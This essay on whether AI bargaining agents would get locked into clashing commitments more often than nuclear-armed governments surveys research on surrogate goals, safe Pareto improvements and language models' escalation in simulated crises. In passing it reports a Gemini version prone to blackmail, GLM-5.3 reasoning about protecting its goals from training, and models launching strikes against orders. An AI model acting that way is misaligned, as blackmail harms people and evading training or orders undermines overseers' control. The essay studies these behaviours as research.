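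| Model | Escalation prompts on which all five answers agreed | Escalation prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 72% | 13% |
| **ERNIE** | 49% | 17% |
| **Claude** | 47% | 17% |
| **GPT** | 47% | 21% |
| **Qwen** | 37% | 27% |
| **Llama** | 36% | 20% |
| **GLM** | 31% | 34% |
| **DeepSeek** | 25% | 42% |
| **All models** | 43% | 24% |

Some of the differences between runs were minor, such as a model threatening conventional force in one run and using it in another. But on about a quarter of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. Such prompts accounted for 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

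The researchers used a setting that lets chance affect each answer, and they shuffled the options every time. The shuffling probably had little effect on the answers, because in the escalation scenarios the models chose each of the five positions in the list about 17% to 23% of the time. The multiple-choice format may matter more. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 of those answers proposed conditional cooperation. A fixed list of options can hide this kind of disposition, which is the kind that matters most in bargaining.

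The models' answers also depended on whom they were advising. On average they chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since real governments have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes cited them. The models' behaviour also didn't carry over from one subject to another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. So an opponent who knows only which model it is facing knows rather little about how firm the agent will be.

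### What happened when models reasoned in Japanese

An even smaller change can matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, a model advised a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and its rival could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and the instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. Nine models each played three versions of the round 30 times in each of four languages. The table shows how often five of them launched in English and in Japanese.

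| Model | Alpha is losing badly | The sides are level | Alpha is far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 10% → 0% | 33% → 0% | 7% → 0% |
| **Gemini Pro 3.1** | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |

Sonnet's launch rate depended more on the language it reasoned in than on the language of the question. In a further test with Claude Sonnet, in which Alpha was far ahead, the prompt also told the model which language to think in. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80% and 7%. Just telling Sonnet to do all its analysis in English seems to have made it far more aggressive, since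 it launched only 40% of the time without that instruction.

In the original English runs with Alpha far ahead, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning contained moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. The model produced its reasoning and its decision together, so these counts cannot show that the moral language caused the restraint. The paper suggests that Japanese carries more associations with the victims of nuclear weapons, although its author could not inspect the models' training data.

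The Claude models' firmness in this game fails the test of being hard to change. An owner could alter it mid-dispute with one sentence, and an opponent who had tested the model in English would not know. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when Alpha was far ahead. The remaining five models launched in most cases whatever the language, so their disposition looks more like a commitment. But they had little reason to hesitate, because launching carried no risk to Alpha and, according to their instructions, Alpha's leaders expected to win. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what they would do against an opponent that could hit back.

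### Installing a disposition on purpose

If a stray instruction can change how a model responds to a conflict, a developer might be able to install a safer response deliberately. One proposal is a surrogate goal, which an owner adds to an agent's goals so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the owner cares about. Surrogate goals are a kind of safe Pareto improvement.

Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent gives up a market. The adverts would cost Bob $1,000 in sales. If the agent gives in 40% of the time and Alice carries out every threat that fails, the adverts cost Bob $600 on average. Now suppose Bob makes his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as it does about the adverts. Alice can threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same 40% chance of success.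 If the agent refuses, she burns $100 and Bob loses nothing.

This works only if Alice believes that the agent takes the new threat as seriously as the old one. If the agent gave in to threats of money-burning only 20% of the time, she would go back to the adverts. Even if it were equally likely to give in to either threat, she would have no reason to switch, so Bob might make his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of real harm.

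Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could follow such a rule. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and compared how often a model gave in to each. They tried three main methods:

- **Prompting:** instructions explained the idea and asked the model to adopt the goal.
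- **Fine-tuning:** further training on example answers taught GPT-3.5 to treat the two kinds of threat alike, using about 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- **Scaffolding:** a program around the model asked it to detect a threat to burn money, then to rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and finally to respond to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate conversation.

A model that knows it is facing a harmless substitute has good reason not to give in, and its refusal would make the substitute useless to the threatener. The separate conversations prevent this failure.

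The researchers also wanted the agents to behave normally when nobody was threatening them, so they used 1,216 further scenarios to check for unwanted effects. For example, an agent with the goal of preventing banknotes from being burned might waste effort campaigning against an art installation that burns them.

| Method | Match between responses to the two kinds of threat | Approximate change in behaviour when money might burn but nobody made a threat |
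|---|---|---|
| **Prompting** | Poor | Just over 5%, or above 10% if the model answered without reasoning first |
| **Fine-tuning** | Best | About 9% |
| **Scaffolding** | Close second | 1% to 5% |

Prompting had other side effects. Claude 3 Opus scored worse on standard tests, mostly because it refused to answer more often, and GPT-4 became much less willing to say whether it agreed with various statements. Scaffolding had little or no effect on such tests, although GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results. Oesterheld and colleagues favour scaffolding overall. The models they tested are several generations old, and newer ones may follow the instructions better.

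While preparing the experiment, the researchers also found that some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. They had to write more elaborate instructions before they could test anything. The models already had bargaining dispositions that probably nobody designed.

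Scaffolding and fine-tuning have opposite weaknesses as commitments. Bob could show Alice the short program around his model, but he could also delete it in a moment. Fine-tuning takes longer to undo, but Alice cannot see it by reading the model's weights. The experiment did not include a threatener, so it did not test whether one would believe in the goal and change its threats.

Some evidence suggests that training can install more general lasting traits. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the highly scored ones become more likely, improved its models' behaviour well beyond the situations used in training. It also reports that the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure. The training targeted beneficial traits such as honesty, not bargaining, but a developer could presumably use the same method to make an agent reliably fair or stubborn.

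### Hard bargainers that nobody chose

Reinforcement learning can also produce a stubborn agent when no developer wants one. This happens most directly when the agent trains against opponents that are still learning. Suppose agents A and B play 1,000 rounds of Chicken, with a loss of 10 points for a clash, and training rewards A for its total score. A always stands firm. B also stands firm for the first ten rounds, then learns that it loses less by yielding and yields from then on. A loses 100 points in the first ten rounds and gains 1 point in each of the remaining 990, for a total of 890. If both had yielded throughout, A would have scored 0.

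Training would therefore reward A for extortion, in the sense of accepting losses until the other side learns to give in. A need not know it is doing this. If another company trains its agent the same way and the two meet after training, neither will still be learning, so neither will give way, and each will lose 10 every round.

This result depends on the opponents and the scoring. An agent that trained only against opponents that never yield would learn to yield, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. A mixture of opponents might teach it to tell them apart. If training scored each round separately, A would get no credit for how its early refusals to yield changed B's later behaviour.

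Stubbornness can also spread when the reward has nothing to do with it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Give every possible answer a score *s*, which is 1 if the answer is firm and 0 if it is not. Let *ω* be the factor by which one step of training changes that answer's probability. The change in the share of firm answers is then

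change in firmness = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if training tends to boost firm answers and negative if it tends to suppress them. The reward does not appear in the equation, so it makes no difference why training boosted those answers.

Suppose half of a model's answers are firm, and a grader rewards only clear writing. Firm answers happen to be clearer, so one step of training multiplies their probability by 1.1 and that of the other answers by 0.9. The covariance between firmness and this multiplier is 0.05, so the share of firm answers rises by five percentage points, from 50% to 55%. If training keeps favouring firm answers by the same ratio, the share reaches 88% after ten steps, even though the grader never rewarded firmness itself.

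Soubki and colleagues first checked this in a simple simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A trait that had no effect on the reward became more common when it occurred with good answers and less common when it occurred with bad ones. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with hints, some of them wrong, and rewarded it only for correct answers. The equation closely tracked the change in how much wrong hints swayed the model. Neither experiment involved bargaining, but the equation applies to any trait that can be scored from a model's answers.

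Training on varied tasks may favour traits that help with many of them. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a simplified mathematical model to compare skills that help with only one task to a general habit of reasoning about how to earn reward. If the habit gives an advantage on many tasks and carries over between them, each task reinforces it, so it can become dominant even if it was rare at the start. The post notes that much of this would apply to other widely useful habits, such as seeking power. If a model practises enough kinds of negotiation, holding out for more might be another such habit. The post says several of its assumptions are unrealistic.

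Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Most arguments about why traits spread have been qualitative, and measurements would let researchers compare and test them.

Experiments on reward-seeking have given mixed results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried a similar test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. A bargaining agent that sought reward would be as firm as it thought its grader wanted, so its behaviour could change if it came to believe nobody was grading it.

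Selection can continue after an agent is deployed. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that a customer gives the next job to the instance that completed the last one, while a platform cuts off instances that break its rules. If customers keep the purchasing agents that get the lowest prices, hard bargainers will become more common. Customers may not notice the deals these agents lose by holding out, especially if standoffs are rare.

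### Many copies of one model

Copies of one model share their training, so they are likely to misjudge the same situations in the same way, whereas human negotiators have different histories and make different mistakes. Suppose each of two agents wrongly stands firm with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The chance that both wrongly stand firm is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10%, that chance rises from 1% when *ρ* is 0 to 10% when *ρ* is 1.

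| How closely mistakes go together (*ρ*) | Both stand firm | Only one stands firm | Both yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 85.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Identical agents are more likely than unrelated ones to settle as equals, but they also crash ten times as often. An owner who tested one agent alone would find the same 10% error rate in every row.

Using copies of one model also links otherwise unrelated disputes. Suppose 1,000 pairs of agents negotiate every day, and each pair has a 1% chance of a clash. If the clashes are unrelated, there will be about ten a day and rarely more than 20. If they all come from one situation that the model misreads, such as a sudden shortage, there may be none for 99 days and 1,000 on the next. The average is still ten a day, but courts, insurers and suppliers that can cope with ten clashes a day may not cope with 1,000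 at once. The Cuban Missile Crisis posed no such risk, because Kennedy and Khrushchev were not handling hundreds of other crises at the same time.

Jensen and colleagues found that even one model often gives different answers to the same question, so copies are less alike than in this worst case. Using models from different developers may help too. In the escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. But models from different companies can still share a weakness, as the five that launched in most cases in every language did. Copies also have one advantage over unrelated agents, because their developer can give them all the same rule for breaking a deadlock, for example that the agent with the lower registration number yields.

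### Noticing a disposition and getting rid of it

A leader who has made a threat usually knows it, but an owner may not know that an agent is stubborn until it has refused a deal. A few tests can miss it. If the agent stands firm in one run out of five, a single test has an 80% chance of missing this, and the owner needs 14 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The owner would have to repeat the tests for each language, deadline and opponent that might change the result.

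A developer who finds the tendency may not be able to remove it easily. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined a version of Gemini that was prone to blackmail in a highly contrived test. It traced the behavior largely to the "teacher", the model that had written the example answers used to train that version. Having a different teacher answer small sets of prompts removed the blackmail, but deleting the same prompts from the training data did not. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes similar experiments in which a student model picked up its teacher's intentions even after researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them. Blackmail is a compellent threat, so a coercive habit can pass from one model to another without anyone intending it. If several companies train on answers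 from the same teacher, their agents may also have unexpected habits in common.

A model might also come to resist being changed. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions might affect later training. In the paper's examples, it appeared to be protecting goals that its developer wanted. The same reasoning could help a model protect unwanted goals by behaving well only during training.

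An owner can end a dispute without retraining a stubborn agent, however, by giving it a new instruction, replacing it with another model or taking over the negotiation. A trained disposition is therefore a weaker commitment than an automatic launch system as long as someone is watching and has time to act. When agents settle disputes in seconds, or an owner has given up the power to intervene, the owner may learn of the problem only after the damage is done. Retraining would then be too slow to help, and the agent's stubbornness would bind it as firmly as a deliberate threat.

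The owner may also prefer to leave the disposition alone. Suppose a company discovers that its purchasing agent almost never backs down and that suppliers have begun to give way. It could publish the test results, explain truthfully that retraining would take months, and say that it never asked for such an agent. Like Schelling's truly obstinate man, the agent would not need to bluff. The company would have turned an accident of training into a commitment by deciding not to fix the agent.

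## Whether AI agents would be locked in more or less often than governments

A company that doesn't intervene when its purchasing agent refuses to compromise has made a commitment, but it is locked in only if the agent meets another party with an incompatible demand and neither side can find a workable way to back out. AI agents might do worse than governments at one of these steps and better at another.

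### Three chances that multiply

The chance that a dispute leads to lock-in is the chance that both parties bind themselves, times the chance that their commitments then clash, times the chance that nobody can undo them in time. The percentages below are invented and only illustrate how these chances combine.

| | Both bind themselves | The commitments clash | Nobody can undo them in time | Lock-in |
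|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two governments** | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0.2% |
| **Two AI agents whose owners can step in** | 50% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| **Two AI agents whose owners cannot step in** | 50% | 20% | 90% | 9% |

The supervised agents bind themselves five times as often as the governments but are locked in no more often. Without supervision, agents are locked in 45 times as often.

Governments seldom bound themselves completely, and even the Soviet Dead Hand left the last decision to an official in a bunker. An AI agent could bind itself more easily, and an owner who wants to bargain hard has a reason to let it. The agent could also commit in stages. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that first commit only to a constraint, such as never accepting less than half, and settle on an exact demand after learning more. Few of today's agents could make even a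 partial commitment that others would believe. If that changes, AI agents will probably bind themselves more often than governments did.

AI agents could clash more or less often than governments. Agents that can read each other's programs can make their demands conditional. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. Two copies of this program could split the prize evenly, but a copy that met a program insisting on 70% would fight. As in any commitment race, each side may also prefer to choose without learning about the other. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”* therefore recommends asking what AI bargainers would plausibly believe about each other, instead of assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the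 best reply to the other's.

The three chances also affect one another. An agent that cannot back out makes a more convincing threat, so an opponent who learns this in time is more likely to yield. Removing the way out can therefore make clashes rarer but harder to end.

### Ways out for governments and for software

Governments usually kept some way out of their commitments, often one that nobody had designed. In September 1962, Kennedy publicly warned of grave issues without saying what he would do, which left him free to choose a blockade over an air strike. He privately agreed to give up the missiles in Turkey. Where a threat depended on people to carry it out, someone could refuse, as the official in the Dead Hand bunker could have.

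An owner can keep some of the flexibility of vague wording by telling a language model to "insist on a fair share" and letting it interpret the phrase. But a contract that a machine enforces needs terms precise enough for a machine to check, so the firmest commitments leave the least room for reinterpretation. The owner can add an escape clause instead, though if the other side can read the code, it will know exactly what triggers the clause and may try to trigger it.

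Private concessions work less well for an agent that has bound itself through code. Kennedy's commitment bound him because other people would see him break it, so he avoided most of the penalty by keeping his concession secret. Secrecy doesn't help a program that cannot sign a deal for less than 60%, because its code blocks the deal whether or not anyone would see it.

Refusal is the least predictable of the three. A model might decline to carry out a threat, but some models in the 2025 study of simulated crises disobeyed by launching strikes. An owner who wants opponents to believe a threat also has a reason to test the model for reluctance and train it away. If every copy of a model has the same training, there may be no equivalent of the one officer who dissents.

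An owner can get out of a commitment by replacing the negotiating agent in seconds, which a country cannot do with its president in the middle of a crisis. As long as somebody is watching the agent, this option may be more useful than all the ways out that human leaders had combined. But like any way out that the other side knows about, it weakens the agent's threats, so the owners who most want to win have a reason to remove it. The main proposal for avoiding this trade-off leaves each side's demands in place and changes what happens when those demands conflict.

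### Fighting a simulated war

That proposal is the safe Pareto improvement, which leaves every party better off whatever its original strategy was. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, it grew out of surrogate goals, which Oesterheld first proposed in unpublished work in 2016.

Suppose two AI agents have each committed to demanding 60 units of a 100-unit resource. If neither can back down, they fight. The war destroys 80 units and the winner takes the other 20. Each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 10. Now suppose both had also committed to simulate the war if their demands clashed, and to honour the result. Nothing is destroyed, the simulated winner takes all 100, and each side expects 50, though neither has lowered its demand. If the simulation is accurate, neither side does worse whoever wins, because the loser gets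 nothing either way and the winner gets 100 instead of 20.

People have tried similar things. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as a possible precedent.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) explains its theory with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. If both countries send armies to claim it, they go to war and each gets a payoff of −3. If only one claims it, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The parliaments trust their commissions but cannot predict how they will play this game, even probabilistically.

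The parliaments can still do better. Each tells its commission to leave the army at home and send only the country's leader to make any demand. It also tells the commission to treat a clash between the two leaders as being as bad as war, perhaps by cutting the commissioners' pay if one happens. The commissions now face a game with the same structure as before, so they should play it the same way. Whenever they would have gone to war, two leaders turn up in the desert without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Each parliament has to make its instructions conditional on the other giving matching ones, because an army would defeat an unarmed delegation.

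The argument assumes only that the commissions never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Nobody has to agree on who deserves the desert. This is an advantage over rules such as the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, which can conflict with each other.

### Why a painless failure could raise demands

The commissioners still lose pay if they clash, so they have as much reason as before to be careful. The most serious objection to the idea is that the two agents in a simulated war have less reason to be careful than before.

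In this example, the agents again split evenly if neither has committed, and an agent that finds the other already committed to demanding 60 gets 40. If a clash would lead to a real war, an agent does better by committing to 60 only if the chance that the other has done the same is below one in four. If the war would be simulated, a clash is worth 50 on average, which is better than accepting 40, so an agent does better by committing whatever the other does. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

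Higher demands may do little damage if both agents always honour the simulation. But if the simulation breaks down, or the opponent never agreed to one, an agent that demanded more because it expected a simulated war would be in a real one.

DiGiovanni replies that an agent should take part only with counterparts whose demands do not depend on whether it does. A counterpart with this property, which he calls participation independence, demands exactly what it would have demanded if the agent had refused, so taking part leaves the agent in no worse a bargaining position than refusing would.

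He illustrates this with two agents negotiating over the values of a successor. A's program demands a 50% share no matter what. B's demands 80% and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. If both programs add a renegotiation clause, they still demand 50% and 80%, but when the demands clash, both sides try to seize control without any doomsday device. This is still bad, but much better than the outcome without the clause. B's program demands 80% whether or not A's has the clause, so A gives nothing away by adding it. If B demanded more from programs with the clause, A could refuse to renegotiate with B.

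Some researchers want a stricter condition called foreknowledge independence, which requires an agent to make the same demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. Suppose an agent would have demanded 50%, but demands 60% from everyone because it expects most opponents to accept a simulated war. It has participation independence, since its demand is the same whether or not an opponent takes part. But an opponent who won't simulate now faces a demand for 60%, when a demand for 50% might have led to an agreement. Whether agents need to meet the stricter condition is an open question.

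### When each agent would choose it alone

An arrangement that would help both sides can still fail if each fears being the only one to adopt it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) asked when agents would separately adopt such an arrangement, each acting on its own possibly mistaken beliefs about the other.

An agent cannot end up worse off by adding a renegotiation clause to its program, as long as nobody treats it worse for having one. If the other program has no matching clause, the agent's program does what it would have done anyway. If the other program has one, both sides get something at least as good as the clash.

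The two sides may still disagree about what to fall back on. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, describes two parties who would both accept a lottery in place of a war, but not the same lottery. Suppose A and B are in dispute over a prize worth 100, and A would win a war nine times in ten. A real war is worth 18 to A and 2 to B. A offers a simulation with the true odds, worth 90 to A and 10 to B, while B offers a coin toss, worth 50 to each. Either lottery would be far better than war for both, but they still have to bargain over which to use, and if each insists on its own, they fight.

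The 2024 paper offers a partial solution. Each program lists a set of outcomes it would accept, and can vary the list depending on the other program. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. An agent can safely list outcomes that leave the other side no better off than if it had conceded everything, because this gives the other side no reason to provoke a conflict. If both agents do this, neither ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything.

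In the game of Chicken, this guarantee is a large improvement because it limits each side's loss to 1, the loss from surrendering, instead of 10 or 1,000. It would rule out mutual destruction between agents that would both rather surrender than be destroyed. The guarantee is much less useful when surrender is itself the worst outcome. In the dispute over 100, conceding everything is worth 0 and a real war is worth 10, so the theorem guarantees no improvement, even though a simulated war would give each side 50. A better theorem of the same kind can't close this gap, because DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that some agents with permissible beliefs would not go beyond the guaranteed minimum.

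The result also rests on assumptions that may fail in practice:

- **Beliefs:** Each agent must expect that opponents will not bargain harder against it for offering a fallback. The argument for this is that bargaining harder would forfeit the fallback. But an opponent might rely on a crude signal, such as whether an agent uses these clauses at all, and treat every user as soft. DiGiovanni also accepts that the published method offers its fallback too freely, which invites exploitation, and thinks that making the offer conditional would fix this.
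- **Timing:** The proof has the agents commit independently of each other. An agent that can announce its commitment first faces different incentives. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument survives, but DiGiovanni says it needs more checking.
- **Verification:** Each agent must be able to check what the other would have demanded in circumstances that never arose. Comparing two sets of weights cannot establish that. A surrogate goal might need less, because the other side would only have to confirm that the agent's goal had changed.

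Somebody also has to make the loser of a simulated war accept the result. The loser may still have everything it needs to fight a real war, so the commitment to honour the result has to be as firm as the demands were.

### Promises that outsiders can check afterwards

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) looks for safe Pareto improvements that don't require readable code. They are based instead on promises that outsiders can check by watching what the parties do. In the paper's example, two countries dispute a sea route opened by melting ice, and each can claim the disputed stretch by announcement or by sending its navy. Before acting, they agree to play a "token game" in which each writes "announcement" or "navy" on a piece of paper. They then reveal the papers and do whatever they agreed in advance for that combination.

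| | Both choose announcement | Only one chooses navy | Both choose navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original dispute** | 2 each | 5 for the navy's side, 0 for the other | −10 each |
| **Token game** | 3.2 each | 5 for the navy's side, 2 for the other | −4 each |

These averages depend on chance. If only one country writes "navy", for example, it has a two-in-three chance of controlling the whole route, including the part in the other's territory, and the other country has a one-in-three chance. Control of the whole route is worth more in total than control of the disputed stretch, so the weaker side can gain without the stronger side losing anything.

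Each token payoff is 0.6 times the original plus 2, so the balance between boldness and caution stays the same. In both games, choosing the navy is worthwhile only while the chance that the other side will do so is below about 23%. The token game therefore avoids the moral hazard of the simulated war, and nobody has to verify how the other side reached its decision. However, failure must still be harmful, so if both sides write "navy", they toss a coin between joint control and an actual naval war. If the toss resulted in war, both countries would want to call it off, and if they expected to do so, the token game would no longer discourage them from writing "navy".

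Promising not to do something can also help both sides. Sauerberg and Oesterheld imagine a lawyer who promises not to write hidden loopholes into a contract, so that the other party no longer insists on a short, rigid one. Finding such promises is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. A computer can, however, quickly work out whether a token game like the one for the sea route would help.

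Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that earlier schemes require transparency that seems unattainable when people make decisions in their own heads. They suggest that reputation or legal contracts could enforce promises instead. Governments could use these methods too, which removes some of the advantage AI agents might have over them. But many AI agents would be better placed to rely on contracts, since two companies' purchasing agents would be subject to courts, while the United States and the Soviet Union had no court that could enforce their agreements.

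### Commitments that allow for new ideas

A commitment can also become harmful because its maker failed to think of something. For example, an agent might bind itself to a demand without realising that some opponents have a quite different idea of fairness. An agent that commits earlier is likely to have missed more. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin) proposes a way to revise such commitments without abandoning them whenever an opponent applies pressure.

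In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who can predict what she will do. She commits never to swerve, expecting him to foresee this and swerve himself. Only when he keeps coming does she realize that some drivers never swerve, whatever she does. If Alice is closed-minded, she ignores this possibility and drives on. If she is open-minded, she estimates the probability she should have given such drivers at the start, had she thought of them, and switches to the plan that would have been best given that estimate. If a crash is ten times as bad for her as swerving, she should swerve when her estimate is above one in ten.

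An ordinary driver who predicts that Alice will swerve once the idea occurs to her can exploit this by driving straight at her to put the idea in her head. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can both always avoid this kind of exploitation and be best by the agent's improved understanding. They would rather accept some exploitation than have Alice ignore a possibility she now takes seriously. In the online discussion of *open minded updatelessness*, a commenter objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply was that Alice gives up nothing by the standard she now accepts, because she follows the plan she should have chosen originally.

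An open-minded policy would release an agent from a commitment in fewer cases than an owner's override would, since ordinary pressure would not be enough. But other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to predict, which would make it a more effective commitment. An agent racing others to commit would then have a reason to adopt a closed-minded policy.

### How early decisions could remove the way out

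These methods help only if they are still available when agents need them. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but does not consider this overwhelmingly likely. Early AIs or their developers might rule out these improvements by mistake.

A sensible safety rule could lock an AI in. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, even to limit the rest of the war. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI has no way of consulting people. An AI could misuse this exception, as it could any permission to change its values, but he considers the risk minimal.

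Whether an agent adopts a surrogate goal before or after deciding what to demand could also matter. An agent that already has the surrogate goal cares about the threats its demands might provoke, whereas one that fixes its demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later absorb the threats, can be reckless without risk to itself. Opponents who recognise this may refuse to direct their threats at the surrogate. A company that let its agents make bargaining commitments now, planning to add a surrogate goal later, might therefore find that it was too late for the surrogate goal to work.

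The Center has begun testing whether current models would make such mistakes. The agenda proposes to look for models that:

- recommend irreversible commitments that rule out a safe Pareto improvement, including when a user asks for one
- fail to suggest a safe Pareto improvement where it would clearly help
- misunderstand the idea after reading an explanation
- make a high-stakes decision without looking into such options, despite having the time and tools to do so.

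The research agenda on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) concentrates on clear errors because training models to bargain differently in general could have large unintended effects. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes the method and what should count as an unambiguous failure. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on the first tests and a benchmark still under construction, but it gives no failure rates and says a staff shortage is holding the work back. The agenda's only finding about current models is anecdotal: they reason poorly about SPIs even with plenty of background material, though they help with some conceptual tasks. This may not last, since models have been improving quickly at other kinds of reasoning, but DiGiovanni is concerned that general progress might not carry over to careful thinking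 about unfamiliar ways of bargaining.

### The case for more lock-in and the case for less

The strongest case that AI agents would be locked in more often than governments rests on their owners' incentives. An owner gains from sending an agent that cannot back down, as long as the other side has not done the same, and AI makes such agents cheap. To make its threats believable, each owner would remove its agent's ways of backing down before anyone could reliably verify what the others had done. When these agents clashed, there would no longer be vague wording, secret concessions or reluctant officers to end the conflict. Greater intelligence might not help. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026) argues that AI trained to treat the rest of the world as a fixed source of feedback is unlikely to cooperate, however good it is at solving problems.

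The strongest argument that AI agents would be locked in less often than governments is that their commitments are easier to inspect, and their owners can replace them without the humiliation that a retreating leader suffers. Agents could also attach a renegotiation clause to any demand, whereas no nuclear power could offer one that its rival could check. Most agents would work for companies or people who can go to court. On this view, governments in nuclear crises were in an unusually bad position because they had no authority above them, communicated slowly and could not prove what they intended.

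Experiments with current models offer little help in choosing between these cases. *LLM Rationalis*, a comparison of human negotiators with four language models, found that the models tended to fix on the extremes of the range where agreement was possible, while people adapted to the situation. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several leading models played the same trading games. The people and the models gained about the same overall, and the models preferred cautious trades. Purpose-built statistical agents bargained aggressively and gained the most, even though others often rejected their offers. Neither result is strong evidence about agents that can bind themselves irrevocably, which is the case that matters most.

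Whether AI agents would be locked in more or less often than governments depends mainly on whether their owners can still step in before a clash does its damage. If owners can, agents should be locked in less often per dispute than governments with the same stakes, even if agents bind themselves more readily. If owners cannot, the result depends on whether agents become able to verify each other's commitments and fallbacks before they become able to make irrevocable threats. If the threats come first, agents would probably do worse than governments, because they would have lost the ways out that humans provide and have nothing to replace them. Competition makes this order more likely, since one owner can build an unstoppable agent alone, while a renegotiation clause is useless until somebody else adopts a matching one.

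Even a low rate of lock-in per dispute could produce many cases, because AI agents might settle millions of disputes a day, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union had only a handful of serious nuclear crises. If one dispute in a million ended in lock-in, there would be several cases a day. In most of them, somebody would lose a contract or a delivery, and a court or an insurer could deal with it. The few agents that controlled weapons or essential services would need a far lower rate than the American and Soviet governments could have promised in 1962.
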